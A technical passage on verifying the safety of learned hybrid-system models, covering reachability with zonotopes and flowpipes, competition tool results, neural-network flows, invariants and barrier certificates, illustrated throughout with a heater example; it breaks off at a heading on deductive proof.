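Suppose the heater from the first section is on and the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. No temperature in this interval triggers a switch, so the flow for the on mode, 0.9x + 3, applies to all of it. The ends move to 0.9 · 19.5 + 3 = 20.55 and 0.9 · 20.5 + 3 = 21.45, so the reachable set at minute 1 is [20.55, 21.45].

The switch-off guard, x ≥ 21, splits this interval in two. Below 21 degrees the heater stays on, and [20.55, 21) moves to [21.495, 21.9). At 21 degrees or above the heater switches off, and [21, 21.45] moves to [19.9, 20.305]. The same calculation gives the next two minutes.

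| Minute | Reachable temperatures (°C) | Mode after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [19.5, 20.5] | on |
| 1 | [20.55, 21.45] | on below 21, off from 21 |
| 2 | [19.9, 20.305] and [21.495, 21.9) | off |
| 3 | [18.91, 19.2745] and [20.3455, 20.71) | on up to 19, off above |
| 4 | (18.1, 18.347], [19.311, 19.639) and [20.019, 20.1] | on for the lowest and highest intervals, off for the middle one |

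The number of intervals has grown from one to three in four minutes. To slow this growth, a tool can merge intervals in the same mode. At minute 2, both intervals are in the off mode after the reading, and the smallest interval that contains them is [19.9, 21.9). This is a valid over-approximation, but about 60% of the merged interval, from 20.305 to 21.495, consists of temperatures that cannot occur at that minute.

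The tool also propagates the false states along with the real ones. One minute later, the merged interval is [18.91, 20.71), which contains 20 degrees, although the exact set does not. The room's actual limits are 17 and 23 degrees, so merging does no harm here. But if 20 degrees were unsafe at minute 3, the tool would report that the model might reach an unsafe state when it cannot.

### Flowpipes in continuous time

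For a linear flow dx/dt = Ax, the state after a time step δ is exactly Φx, where Φ = e^(Aδ), so multiplying a set by Φ moves the whole set forward by one step. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Frehse, 2008) shows why computing sets only at the sampled times is not enough. A falling ball can be just above the floor at one sample and below it at the next. If no sampled set touches the guard x = 0, the algorithm misses the bounce.

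A flowpipe therefore has to cover the time between samples. The first piece, Ω₀, must contain every state the system can reach between time 0 and δ. To build it, the algorithm takes the initial set X₀ and its image ΦX₀, forms the smallest convex set around both, and enlarges this set enough to cover the curvature of the paths between them. Later pieces follow from

Ω_(k+1) = ΦΩ_k ⊕ V.

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums a + b with a from one set and b from the other. The set V contains everything that inputs and disturbances can add to the state in one step. If the flow is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, a box of radius (e^(‖A‖δ) − 1)/‖A‖ · sup‖Bu‖ is large enough for V, where sup‖Bu‖ is the largest value of ‖Bu‖ over the allowed inputs.

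Nonlinear flows have no such formula. One solution, which Frehse calls hybridization, is to split the state space into small regions and replace the flow in each region with a simpler one, plus a disturbance large enough to cover the difference. Smaller regions need a smaller disturbance. Frehse applies this to an electronic oscillator built around a tunnel diode, whose current depends nonlinearly on voltage. The computation took 72 seconds and 127 megabytes of memory.

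### Zonotopes

Every step of the recurrence needs a linear map and a Minkowski sum, so a tool should store sets in a form that makes both cheap. The most common choice is the zonotope, a centre c plus a sum of line segments, which one describes by vectors v₁, …, v_m called generators:

Z = { c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 }.

A linear map acts on the centre and on each generator separately. A Minkowski sum adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators:

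ΦZ = (Φc, ⟨Φv₁, …, Φv_m⟩)

Z ⊕ Z′ = (c + c′, ⟨v₁, …, v_m, v′₁, …, v′_m′⟩).

In one dimension a zonotope is an interval. The heater's starting interval [19.5, 20.5] has centre 20 and one generator, 0.5. The on flow moves the centre to 0.9 · 20 + 3 = 21 and the generator to 0.45, which gives [20.55, 21.45] again. If an unexplained disturbance can add or remove up to 0.1 degrees a minute, the Minkowski sum appends a second generator, 0.1, and the set becomes [20.45, 21.55].

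Frehse compares zonotopes with two other ways of storing a set in n dimensions.

| Stored as | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron (a list of linear inequalities) | cost grows as n³ | cost grows exponentially with n | join the two lists |
| Zonotope | cost grows as n² | join the two lists | result is not a zonotope |
| Ellipsoid | cost grows as n² | result is not an ellipsoid | result is not an ellipsoid |

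Zonotopes are good at following a flow and bad at meeting a guard. Polyhedra have the opposite problem.

### How the error grows

In n dimensions, V usually adds at least n generators per step, so a five-dimensional system has thousands of generators after a thousand steps. Tools limit the number by replacing a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. The next step then transforms and enlarges the extra states as well, a problem known as the wrapping effect.

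Frehse says that the approximation error can grow exponentially when an algorithm encloses the reachable set in a box at every step. For example, a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step is back where it started after eight steps. If the algorithm encloses it in an upright box after every step and turns that box in the next step, the side of the box grows by a factor of √2 each time. After eight steps, it is 16 times as long as the side of the square.

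Within a single mode there is a remedy. Unrolling the recurrence gives

Ω_k = Φ^k Ω₀ ⊕ S_k, where S_k = V ⊕ ΦV ⊕ … ⊕ Φ^(k−1)V.

The algorithm keeps Φ^k Ω₀ and Φ^k V exactly, and it simplifies a set only when adding it to the running sum S_k, which it never transforms. If it replaces each of these sets with its bounding box, the sum of the boxes is exactly the bounding box of the true sum, so the error does not accumulate. The number of operations for N steps also falls from the order of N²n³ to Nn³.

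Guards reintroduce the error because they can cut a zonotope into a shape that is not a zonotope. For example, cutting a corner off a square leaves a pentagon, which is not a zonotope because it is not symmetric about a centre. The tool has to enclose the pentagon in a larger set, which becomes the start of the next flowpipe. Several pieces of a flowpipe usually touch the same guard, one for each time step during the crossing. Bogomolov and colleagues enclose them all in one box, which limits the number of sets but, like the merged heater intervals, adds states that cannot occur. If a model switches frequently, its computed reachable set loses precision at each switch, even when the model's flows are simple.

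### What no algorithm can decide

Better set representations reduce these errors, but safety remains undecidable in general. Frehse notes that this is true even of linear hybrid automata, whose rates of change only have to satisfy linear constraints that do not depend on the state. Each step can be computed exactly for these automata, but the search may never reach a fixed point.

Reachability is decidable for some narrower classes, including timed automata and initialised rectangular automata. In an initialised rectangular automaton, every variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval, and a switch that changes this interval must also reset the variable. The heater belongs to neither class because the rate at which the room warms depends on its temperature.

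Another way around undecidability is to allow a procedure to run forever only on borderline models, where an arbitrarily small change would alter the answer. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) belongs to this line of work. This exception matters little for a learned model, because its parameters contain errors anyway and a verdict that depended on their exact values would be useless.

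### Searching for a concrete bad run

When the computed set overlaps the unsafe set, falsification can sometimes confirm the danger by finding a concrete run from an allowed state to an unsafe one.

Bogomolov and colleagues use the reachability result to guide this search. The explored sets contain a sequence of modes that might lead to the unsafe region. For each mode in the sequence, an optimiser chooses a starting state and a length of stay, which define a path segment. It then adjusts these choices to reduce the total distance between the end of each segment, after the reset, and the start of the next. If the distance reaches zero, the segments form a single run, and a final check tests whether the run satisfies the invariant conditions. The computed sets also limit where each segment can lie, which reduces the optimiser's search space. The method usually found unsafe runs faster and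 more consistently than an earlier version without these limits, especially when the runs were long.

Other falsifiers need only a simulator. They give each run a robustness value, which measures how far the run stays from violating the specification and is negative if the run violates it. For the heater, the value is the smallest distance between the temperature and the limits of 17 and 23 degrees. The run in the first section peaks at 21.09 and never goes below 18.98, so its value is 1.91. A run that starts at 20.9 with the heater on reaches 21.81, so its value is at most 1.19. A falsifier looks for starts and inputs that lower the value. With starts between 19 and 21 degrees, the value can get arbitrarily close to 1.1 but never below it, so the search would find no violation, but that would not prove that the heater is safe.

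*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model to choose the inputs. In one benchmark, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each input consists of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6, a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which violates the specification. A numerical optimiser works only with ten unnamed numbers, whereas the language model also receives the names of the signals and the outputs of earlier runs. The language model needed fewer simulations on average than any of the established tools on 14 of 21 specifications, and on six it typically found a violation in the first simulation.

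An unsafe run of a learned model may mean that the machine is unsafe or that the model is wrong. An engineer can find out which by replaying the run on a test bench from the same initial state and with the same inputs. If the machine does not follow the predicted run, the engineer can use the recording to see where the model needs correcting and add the recording to the training traces.

### The tools and their latest results

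SpaceEx handles linear flows and describes a set by how far it extends in chosen directions. Other tools still read its file format for hybrid automata, although SpaceEx itself is no longer used in competitions. Flow* handles nonlinear flows with Taylor models, which are described below. CORA is a MATLAB toolbox for linear and nonlinear systems, built largely around zonotopes and their extensions. JuliaReach, written in Julia, offers several algorithms, some based on zonotopes and some on the same directional description as SpaceEx.

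The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems holds an annual friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, in which developers run their tools on shared benchmarks. Four tools, including SpaceEx, took part in the linear category in 2021 (Althoff, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*). By 2026 only CORA and JuliaReach remained (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table shows some of their times in seconds. A dash means the report gives no time for that tool.

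| Benchmark | Continuous variables | Switching | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated system | 5,000 | none | 26.7 | – |
| Powertrain with play between the gears | 51 | three modes | 227 | 0.009 |
| Three-vehicle platoon, radio can fail at any time, distance limit 42 m | 9, plus the lead vehicle's acceleration as input | two modes | 25.0 | 180 |
| Gearbox, second of two starting sets | 4 | impacts between gear teeth | 2.4 | 3.2 |
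| Electromechanical brake with timing jitter | 4, plus a clock | 1,001 switches | 32.1 | 0.17 |

The organisers do not rank the tools, and the times are not a fair comparison because developers often tune their tools by hand for each benchmark. JuliaReach, for example, uses a special method for the brake, whose switches depend only on a clock. The random systems better reflect what an ordinary user would experience, because the organisers generate them on the server and the developers cannot see them in advance. CORA solved these systems at all six sizes, from 10 to 5,000 variables, in under 50 seconds each. JuliaReach has times for only the three smallest.

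Size no longer seems to be the main obstacle for linear flows without switches. CORA handled a heat-flow model with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes. Switching can make a far smaller system difficult. The gearbox has only four continuous variables, but its behaviour depends so strongly on the starting state that the organisers had to shrink the starting set. One reachable set may also touch several guards at once.

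Most of these proofs cover a limited time. But for one version of the platoon, CORA proved a minimum distance for all time by enlarging the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1% and checking that the system later came back inside the enlarged set. This took 162 seconds.

There is less evidence for nonlinear hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a nonlinear category with six tools and seven benchmarks, but only two of the benchmarks have hybrid features. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) reports four tools and eleven benchmarks for systems with piecewise constant rates. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network category in which the networks are controllers and the plants are mostly handwritten equations. An engineer with a learned nonlinear automaton therefore has few published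 results to consult.

### Why learned automata are hard to verify

People usually write hybrid automata with a few modes and clear boundaries, but a learning algorithm need not produce that structure. The automata it returns tend to have three features that slow a reachability tool or make its result less precise.

A large number of modes can make the reachable set hard to compute. The engine model that Gurung and colleagues learned had 37 modes and 137 transitions, or 3.7 ways out of each mode on average. If every transition stayed possible, there would be about 480,000 sequences of ten switches. Usually many are impossible, and a tool can save time by skipping them. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) translates driving and drone scenarios into hybrid automata and expands only the combinations of modes that a run can reach. It verified a scenario with seven agents and 37 modes in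 90 seconds on a laptop. On multi-agent scenarios it was about ten times as fast as JuliaReach, but its reachable sets were looser. Skipping impossible sequences does not help if the learned guards are so wide that nearly every sequence is possible.

Wide or overlapping guards are the next difficulty. García Soto and colleagues' heater model, for instance, had guards wider than the true ones by the learning tolerance. Suppose a learned guard lets the heater switch off from 20.9 degrees, while the on mode may continue up to 21.1. Between these temperatures the heater may switch off or stay on, so the tool has to follow both possibilities. From [20.55, 21.45], the states that stay on reach as high as 21.99 instead of 21.9, and those that switch off fall as low as 19.81 instead of 19.9.

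In continuous time the switch can happen at any moment inside the overlap, which takes far more computation to cover. In a spacecraft benchmark from the linear category, the spacecraft approaches a target and may abort the manoeuvre. CORA needed 10.9 seconds when the abort happened at exactly 120 minutes, 17.5 seconds when it could happen at any time in a 5-minute window, 27.4 seconds for a 25-minute window, and 239 seconds for a four-hour window. JuliaReach took under 2 seconds on each of the three narrower cases but has no result for the four-hour window.

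Learned automata can also divide the state space into tiny regions, for example when a learner approximates a curved flow with many linear ones. A reachable set one degree wide that crosses regions 0.1 degrees wide splits into at least ten pieces at every step. Each piece needs its own intersection, and merging the pieces adds states the model cannot reach. Frehse also found that smaller regions lead to coefficients with more digits and make fixed points harder to reach. He rounded the coefficients outwards, which keeps the result valid. Large problems were infeasible without this rounding, but the error it adds has no bound.

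An engineer can often reduce all three problems by learning a coarser model, as García Soto and colleagues did when they relaxed the tolerance for their heater. The safety margin then has to cover a larger distance between the model and the recorded data.

### Flows that are neural networks

In some learned models, such as Lützow and colleagues' model of a brake's hydraulic unit, the flow is a neural network. The recurrence for linear flows does not apply to such models, and a network with thousands of neurons has too many linear pieces to treat each one as a mode. Tools instead combine Taylor models for the motion with bound propagation for the network.

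A Taylor model encloses a function in a polynomial plus an error interval. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x² lies within 0.125 of x − 0.125, so x − 0.125 with the interval [−0.125, 0.125] is a Taylor model of x². To enclose the solution of a differential equation over a short time step, the algorithm first finds an approximating polynomial and guesses an error interval I₀. It then substitutes the polynomial plus I₀ into the integral form of the equation, which produces a new interval I₁. If I₁ lies inside I₀, the enclosure is valid for the whole step. Otherwise the algorithm tries a larger I₀.

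Bound propagation encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs max(0, x), so if x is between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. When the upper and lower bounds have the same slope, as they do here, together they form a linear Taylor model. Here it is 0.5x + 0.25 with the interval [−0.25, 0.25]. The CROWN method combines the linear bounds of individual neurons backwards through the layers.

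*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses this correspondence in a tool called DiffReach. Earlier tools converted the Taylor model into a plain box before passing it to the network. The box loses how the variables depend on each other, for example that a drone further left is also moving faster, which makes later sets larger. DiffReach keeps the linear form throughout. It also restricts the polynomials to a fixed size so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

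Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on 128 random starting sets over ten steps. On a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, it was about 100 times as fast as applying CROWN to all the steps together, and its sets were only slightly larger. On known equations for a quadrotor drone, it took about as long as immrax, a tool based on interval arithmetic, but up to 95% of immrax's results were infinitely large. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, DiffReach computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, its set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the region that 100,000 simulated runs covered.

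Precision was worse in other cases. For a ten-joint arm, the computed set of possible hand positions was about 1.8 times as wide as the range of simulated positions in one direction and almost 2 times as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to about 1.5 and 1.4. Precision was worse still when a neural controller flew the quadrotor for five times the usual period. In that test, 42% of the computed sets were infinitely large, and the others typically had 18.6 times the volume that simulation suggested. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced these figures to 24% and 6.2.

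Shen and Chou also train the network to be easier to verify, by penalising both its prediction error and the size of the reachable sets that DiffReach computes. The resulting networks predicted nearly as well as ordinary ones and had much tighter reachable sets. A planner using these networks controlled a real robot arm as it pushed a T-shaped object, and updated the plan about ten times a second.

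Shen and Chou say that the guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and that covering the real robot requires adding bounds on the model error. The penalty may also train a network to keep nearby states together when the real system spreads them apart, and the network's reachable sets will then be small and leave out real behaviour. Measuring prediction error on long runs reduces this risk, but the problem cannot be detected from the reachable sets. Shen and Chou list hybrid systems and systems with many contacts as a remaining difficulty, so DiffReach does not yet solve the problem of guards.

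### Replacing the flow by a simpler network

Another approach is to verify a smaller model and account for its error. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, take a known function f that governs a system and train a network N to imitate it. They then prove that, for every state x in a region,

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε,

where the norm is the largest error in any coordinate. Every run of the original system that stays in the region is then also a run of the system x(k+1) = N(x(k)) + d, for some disturbance d of size at most ε at each step. If the simpler system is safe under every such disturbance, the original is safe too.

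To prove the bound, their algorithm divides the region into boxes. In each box it replaces f with a linear function plus a bounded remainder, and a network verifier then looks for a state where the error could exceed ε. If there is none, the algorithm certifies the box. If the verifier returns a state, the algorithm evaluates f there to check whether the error does exceed ε. If it does, the state is a counterexample. Otherwise the linear function was too crude, so the algorithm splits the box and tries again.

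The older method gives the nonlinear formula directly to dReal, a general solver. For networks with three layers of 64 neurons, dReal exceeded a one-hour limit on eight of the ten test systems. The new method certified all ten, including a seven-dimensional spacecraft model, in at most 95 seconds each. For a water tank, it took 0.56 seconds, while dReal took 459 seconds.

In another test, a network had learned to predict 50 steps of a simple nonlinear system with a mean squared error of 0.002. The algorithm certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03% of the region and found 29 counterexamples in the rest, which the mean squared error did not reveal. The algorithm also identifies the certified boxes, so an engineer can keep the system inside them, provided that the reachable set stays there too.

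The size of ε matters because the disturbance acts at every step. In the heater's on mode, an error of up to 0.1 degrees a minute adds at most 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 degree in each direction, because the factor 0.9 shrinks earlier errors. If a flow amplifies errors instead, the accumulated error has no such limit.

Mathiesen and colleagues also applied the method to a network that had learned a chaotic system from recorded trajectories. They replaced this network, which had 4.2 million parameters, with one that had about 67,000, and checked the small network against the large one with ε = 0.6. The check took more than 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. This kind of certificate bounds the distance between two networks. The method cannot bound the distance from the large network to the physical system, because it needs linear bounds on f, and nobody has these for a machine known only through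 its traces.

### Hardness in low dimensions

Recent theory shows that a low dimension alone does not make a neural flow easy to verify, although the spacecraft model suggests that small systems should be manageable. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier proofs used one neuron for each yes-or-no variable of a logic puzzle. The hard networks were therefore wide, and narrow ones might still have been easy.

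Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that they are not. They study a system x(k+1) = N(x(k)) with four state variables between 0 and 1, where N is a ReLU network with at most four neurons in each layer. The question is whether any start in a given box reaches another given box. The difficulty depends on the time limit T:

- If the input spells out T as a row of T marks, so that a long horizon also makes the problem statement long, the question is NP-complete.
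- If the input gives T as an ordinary binary number, the question is NEXP-complete, and every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.
- If there is no time limit, the question is undecidable.

The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One number stores the part of the machine's tape to the left of its reading head, and another stores the rest together with the machine's internal state. Both use base-4 digits restricted to 1 and 3. This leaves a gap between numbers that begin with different digits, so a continuous function such as a ReLU network can extract the first digit. Most points in the starting box do not encode a tape. The fourth variable rules these out by rising permanently above zero as soon as the network reads an invalid digit. Reaching the target box then means that the simulated machine halts, which no algorithm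 can decide in general.

The results also hold for neural differential equations, whose flow is a network, when a solver advances them in discrete steps, and five dimensions are enough. With six neurons per layer, a version of the problem with a small tolerance is also NP-complete for the common smooth activation functions, so the difficulty does not depend on the corners of ReLU or on infinite precision.

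These theorems concern the worst case, and a network trained on brake data is unlikely to simulate a Turing machine. They also concern exact answers, so they do not rule out DiffReach, which can return a set too large to give a conclusive verdict. But they do rule out any method that is always fast and always conclusive, even for a learned flow with five variables. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification grows with the number of steps and not with the width of the network, and that the remaining hope is to restrict the dynamics or the parameters. Training a network to have small reachable sets is one such restriction. A proof that does not follow the system step by step avoids the long horizon.

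## Proving safety for unlimited time with invariants

A reachable set that covers 50 seconds doesn't establish what happens after that. Computing further ahead still leaves later times unchecked, and the over-approximation may grow until it overlaps the unsafe region. Even short horizons can be demanding to compute for nonlinear systems. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* that a 2025 competition benchmark on predator and prey populations covered only 3.64 time units.

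An invariant removes the time limit. A set I proves that a hybrid automaton is safe forever if it meets three conditions:

1. I contains every initial state.
2. I contains no unsafe state.
3. Every flow and every switch preserves I. Motion within a mode that starts in I stays in I, and a switch from a state in I, including its reset, leads to a state in I.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in I by condition 1, and each step keeps it in I by condition 3. No state in I is unsafe by condition 2, so the system never enters an unsafe state. Condition 3 concerns only one step at a time, so the proof holds for runs of any length.

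### An invariant for the heater

For the heater, we can use I = [18.1, 21.9]. This interval contains every starting temperature (19.5 to 20.5 degrees) and no unsafe ones (below 17 or above 23), so it meets the first two conditions. The third condition has two cases.

- If the heater is on after a reading, the reading was below 21. The flow 0.9x + 3 takes [18.1, 21) to [19.29, 21.9).
- If the heater is off after a reading, the reading was above 19. The flow 0.9x + 1 takes (19, 21.9] to (18.1, 20.71].

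Both results lie inside I, so the model is safe for all time. The proof does not require tracking the reachable set, which had split into three intervals after four minutes.

If an unexplained disturbance can add or remove up to 0.2 degrees each minute, the interval [17.9, 22.1] is invariant. With the heater on, the next temperature is at least 19.11 − 0.2 = 18.91 and below 21.9 + 0.2 = 22.1. With the heater off, it is above 18.1 − 0.2 = 17.9 and at most 20.89 + 0.2 = 21.09. The same argument works for disturbances of up to 1.1 degrees, and at 1.1 the invariant is the whole safe range from 17 to 23. With a larger disturbance, a room just below 21 degrees with the heater on can exceed 23 degrees.

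### Barrier certificates

When a model has several variables, an interval cannot describe the invariant, but a function B can. B is called a barrier certificate if it is at most zero at every initial state, is positive at every unsafe state, and cannot rise above zero along any run. The invariant is the set where B ≤ 0. For the undisturbed heater, B(x) = |x − 20| − 1.9 is a barrier certificate.

A hybrid automaton usually needs a separate function B_m for each mode m, as in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013). The functions must satisfy four conditions:

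1. B_m(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state (m, x).
2. B_m(x) > 0 at every unsafe state (m, x).
3. Along the flow dx/dt = f_m(x), ∇B_m(x) · f_m(x) < 0 wherever B_m(x) = 0.
4. For every switch from m to m′ with reset r, B_m′(r(x)) ≤ 0 at every x in the guard with B_m(x) ≤ 0.

The product in condition 3 is the rate at which B_m changes along the motion. If this rate is negative on the boundary, no run can cross it outwards. In discrete time the condition becomes B_m(f_m(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B_m(x) ≤ 0. Separate functions let each mode have its own boundary, so in the heater the set for the on mode can end at 21 degrees and the set for the off mode can start at 19.

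Condition 3 applies only where B_m is zero, which makes it hard for an algorithm to enforce while it is still searching for B_m. Many methods therefore require that B never increases anywhere. The heater's B does not meet this stricter requirement, although the room is safe: when the room cools from 20 to 19 degrees with the heater off, B rises from −1.9 to −0.9. The 2013 paper uses a compromise, dB/dt ≤ λB for a fixed negative number λ. This lets B rise while it is negative, but the maximum rate shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. The paper also describes a hybrid system that has no certificate for λ = 0, whatever its unsafe set.

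*On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* (Anand, Jungers and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that may switch between any modes at any time. Its method assigns barrier functions to the nodes of a graph whose paths represent sequences of modes. The paper proves that the graph must include every possible sequence, because for any graph that omits one, there is an unsafe system with functions that satisfy all the graph's conditions. A learned automaton that lacks one of the machine's switches also omits sequences, so it can have a valid certificate while the machine is unsafe.

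Anand et al. and Samari et al. both stress that failing to find a certificate is inconclusive. The system may be unsafe, or the search may have covered the wrong kind of function.

### Searching for a certificate

The classical search uses a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be positive on some region. This is hard to check in general, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. For the heater, take B(x) = (x − 20)² − 4. To show that B is positive from 23 degrees upwards, one can write

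(x − 20)² − 4 = (x − 23)² + 6(x − 23) + 5.

The square is never negative, the middle term is not negative when x ≥ 23, and 5 is positive. A sum-of-squares program uses convex optimisation to find the coefficients of B and multipliers such as the 6. *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) applies this method to hybrid systems with polynomial dynamics and looks for one polynomial per mode.

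The optimiser works with rounded numbers, so its squares may add up to something slightly different from the required polynomial. The 2011 paper adds a symbolic step to make the result exact. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked seven stability certificates from a sum-of-squares tool against the exact conditions, and four failed. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of variables, which in practice limits the method to polynomials of low degree.

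Neural networks can represent a wider range of functions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a learner and a verifier take turns:

1. The learner trains a network to satisfy the certificate conditions at sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates a condition. It is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints.
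3. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds this counterexample to the samples and trains again. If the verifier shows that none exists, the certificate is valid.

There is no general guarantee that the loop will end.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with a weaker condition. A k-inductive certificate B may rise by up to ε in each step, provided that it is never higher than it was k steps earlier. Since B could reach (k − 1)ε in between, it must exceed that value at every unsafe state. When k = 1, the condition is that B never increases.

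Wooding and colleagues tested a two-variable system with k = 2 and ε = 0.1, using a network with four hidden neurons. When the solver rejected the first candidate, the learner added 20 points near the counterexample and retrained. The second candidate passed. That function failed the ordinary conditions, where k = 1, but another function might pass them.

The model for this test was learned from a single trajectory of seven samples and a list of six candidate terms, such as sin²(x₁). The model is exact if the data are noise-free and sufficiently varied, and the list contains every term in the true dynamics. The proof then also holds for the system itself. For a physical machine, each of these assumptions needs its own justification.

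### A margin for the learning error

Usually the learned flow f̂ differs from the true flow f, so the certificate needs some slack. Suppose that ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ γ at every state where B(x) ≤ 0. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of B, meaning that |B(x) − B(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. In discrete time,

B(f(x)) ≤ B(f̂(x)) + L‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ B(f̂(x)) + Lγ.

The real system therefore keeps B ≤ 0 if the model satisfies

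B(f̂(x)) ≤ −Lγ whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

To apply the inequality to the heater, let B(x) = |x − 20| − 2.1, so that L = 1 and B ≤ 0 on [17.9, 22.1]. If the temperature starts in this interval, the model's next temperature is between 18.1 and 21.9, where B is at most −0.2. The certificate therefore remains valid for any learning error of up to 0.2 degrees per step.

In continuous time, the gradient of B replaces the Lipschitz constant:

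dB/dt = ∇B · f̂ + ∇B · (f − f̂) ≤ ∇B · f̂ + ‖∇B‖γ.

The model must therefore satisfy ∇B · f̂ < −‖∇B‖γ wherever B = 0, so that on the boundary B decreases faster than the error can increase it.

The margin Lγ should be required only at the boundary of the invariant. If B had to decrease by Lγ at every step throughout the invariant, it would decrease without limit, which is impossible for a continuous function on a closed and bounded set.

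In *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems*, Robey, Lindemann and colleagues (2021) give these margins for hybrid systems with a controller, using the gradient for flows and the Lipschitz constant for resets. Their error bounds can vary with the state and the input, so the margin can be small where the model is accurate. They tested the method in simulation on a simple two-legged walker. However, they assume the regions where the system flows and where it switches are known, so their margin covers errors in the flows and resets but not a misplaced guard, which can send the system into a different mode.

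A certificate without a margin for model error still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. Suppose the model f̂ satisfies ∇B · f̂ ≤ −αB for some rate α > 0, L bounds the size of the gradient, and γ bounds the model error. The real system then satisfies dB/dt ≤ −αB + Lγ, so the enlarged set {B ≤ Lγ/α} is invariant for it. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) restates this known result and explains how to use it. The enlarged set may contain unsafe states, so a designer can shift the certificate inwards to compensate, but then has to verify the inequality again on the new boundary. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) transfers a certificate from an abstract model to a more complex system by adding a margin for the mismatch.

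The error bound must also cover every variable that affects safety, including any that are missing from the traces. Mootz and colleagues construct a system whose safety depends on an observed variable x₁ and a hidden variable x₂, which grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. The model of x₁ is exact, so γ = 0. Two runs have identical inputs and x₁ = 0 throughout, but x₂ stays at zero in one and grows until the system is unsafe in the other. No monitor that receives only x₁ and the input can distinguish the two runs. In a heater log that contains only room temperatures, the hidden variable could be the temperature of the heating element.

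### Certificates from samples alone

A Lipschitz argument can also produce a certificate directly from data, with no fitted model. The engineer chooses states that cover the region, so that every state is within a distance ϱ of a sample. From each of them, the engineer runs the machine for one step and records the result. Write each certificate condition as c(x) ≤ 0, let μ be the largest value of c at the samples, and let K be a Lipschitz constant of c. Any state x has a sample x_i within ϱ, so

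c(x) ≤ c(x_i) + Kϱ ≤ μ + Kϱ.

If μ + Kϱ ≤ 0, the condition holds at every state, including those the engineer never tested. Samari and colleagues review methods of this kind, which give certainty for a deterministic system. The scenario approach, covered in a later section, samples at random and allows a small probability of violation.

For example, suppose the heater is on, the room is between 17 and 21 degrees, and the next temperature must not exceed 23. Then c(x) is the next temperature minus 23. Eight samples, from 17.25 to 20.75 in steps of 0.5, cover the range with ϱ = 0.25. The largest sampled value of c is 21.675 − 23 = −1.325, at 20.75 degrees. If the engineer knows that K is at most 1, then c is at most −1.325 + 0.25 = −1.075 across the whole range. This is below zero, so eight runs are enough to prove the condition.

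The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of variables. With eight samples per variable, two variables need 64 runs, five need 32,768 and ten need more than a billion. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also derives a sample requirement that grows exponentially with the dimension. Samari and colleagues add that each run must start from a prescribed state, so the method mainly suits simulators.

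Switching also makes a single Lipschitz constant for both modes useless in practice. Near the 19-degree threshold, a difference of 0.01 degrees can change the heater's next temperature by about 2 degrees, so the constant would be about 200. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) sets separate density and Lipschitz conditions for flows and for switches. To sample this way, an engineer has to know which side of the guard each state is on.

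The Lipschitz constant is itself an assumption. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known upper bound, which need not be tight. The paper on sample-efficient certification estimates the constant as the steepest change between pairs of samples, but this is only a lower bound on the true constant. If the system changes more steeply somewhere between the samples, the certificate may be wrong. More data can reveal such an error but cannot prove that there is none.

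### Deductive proof

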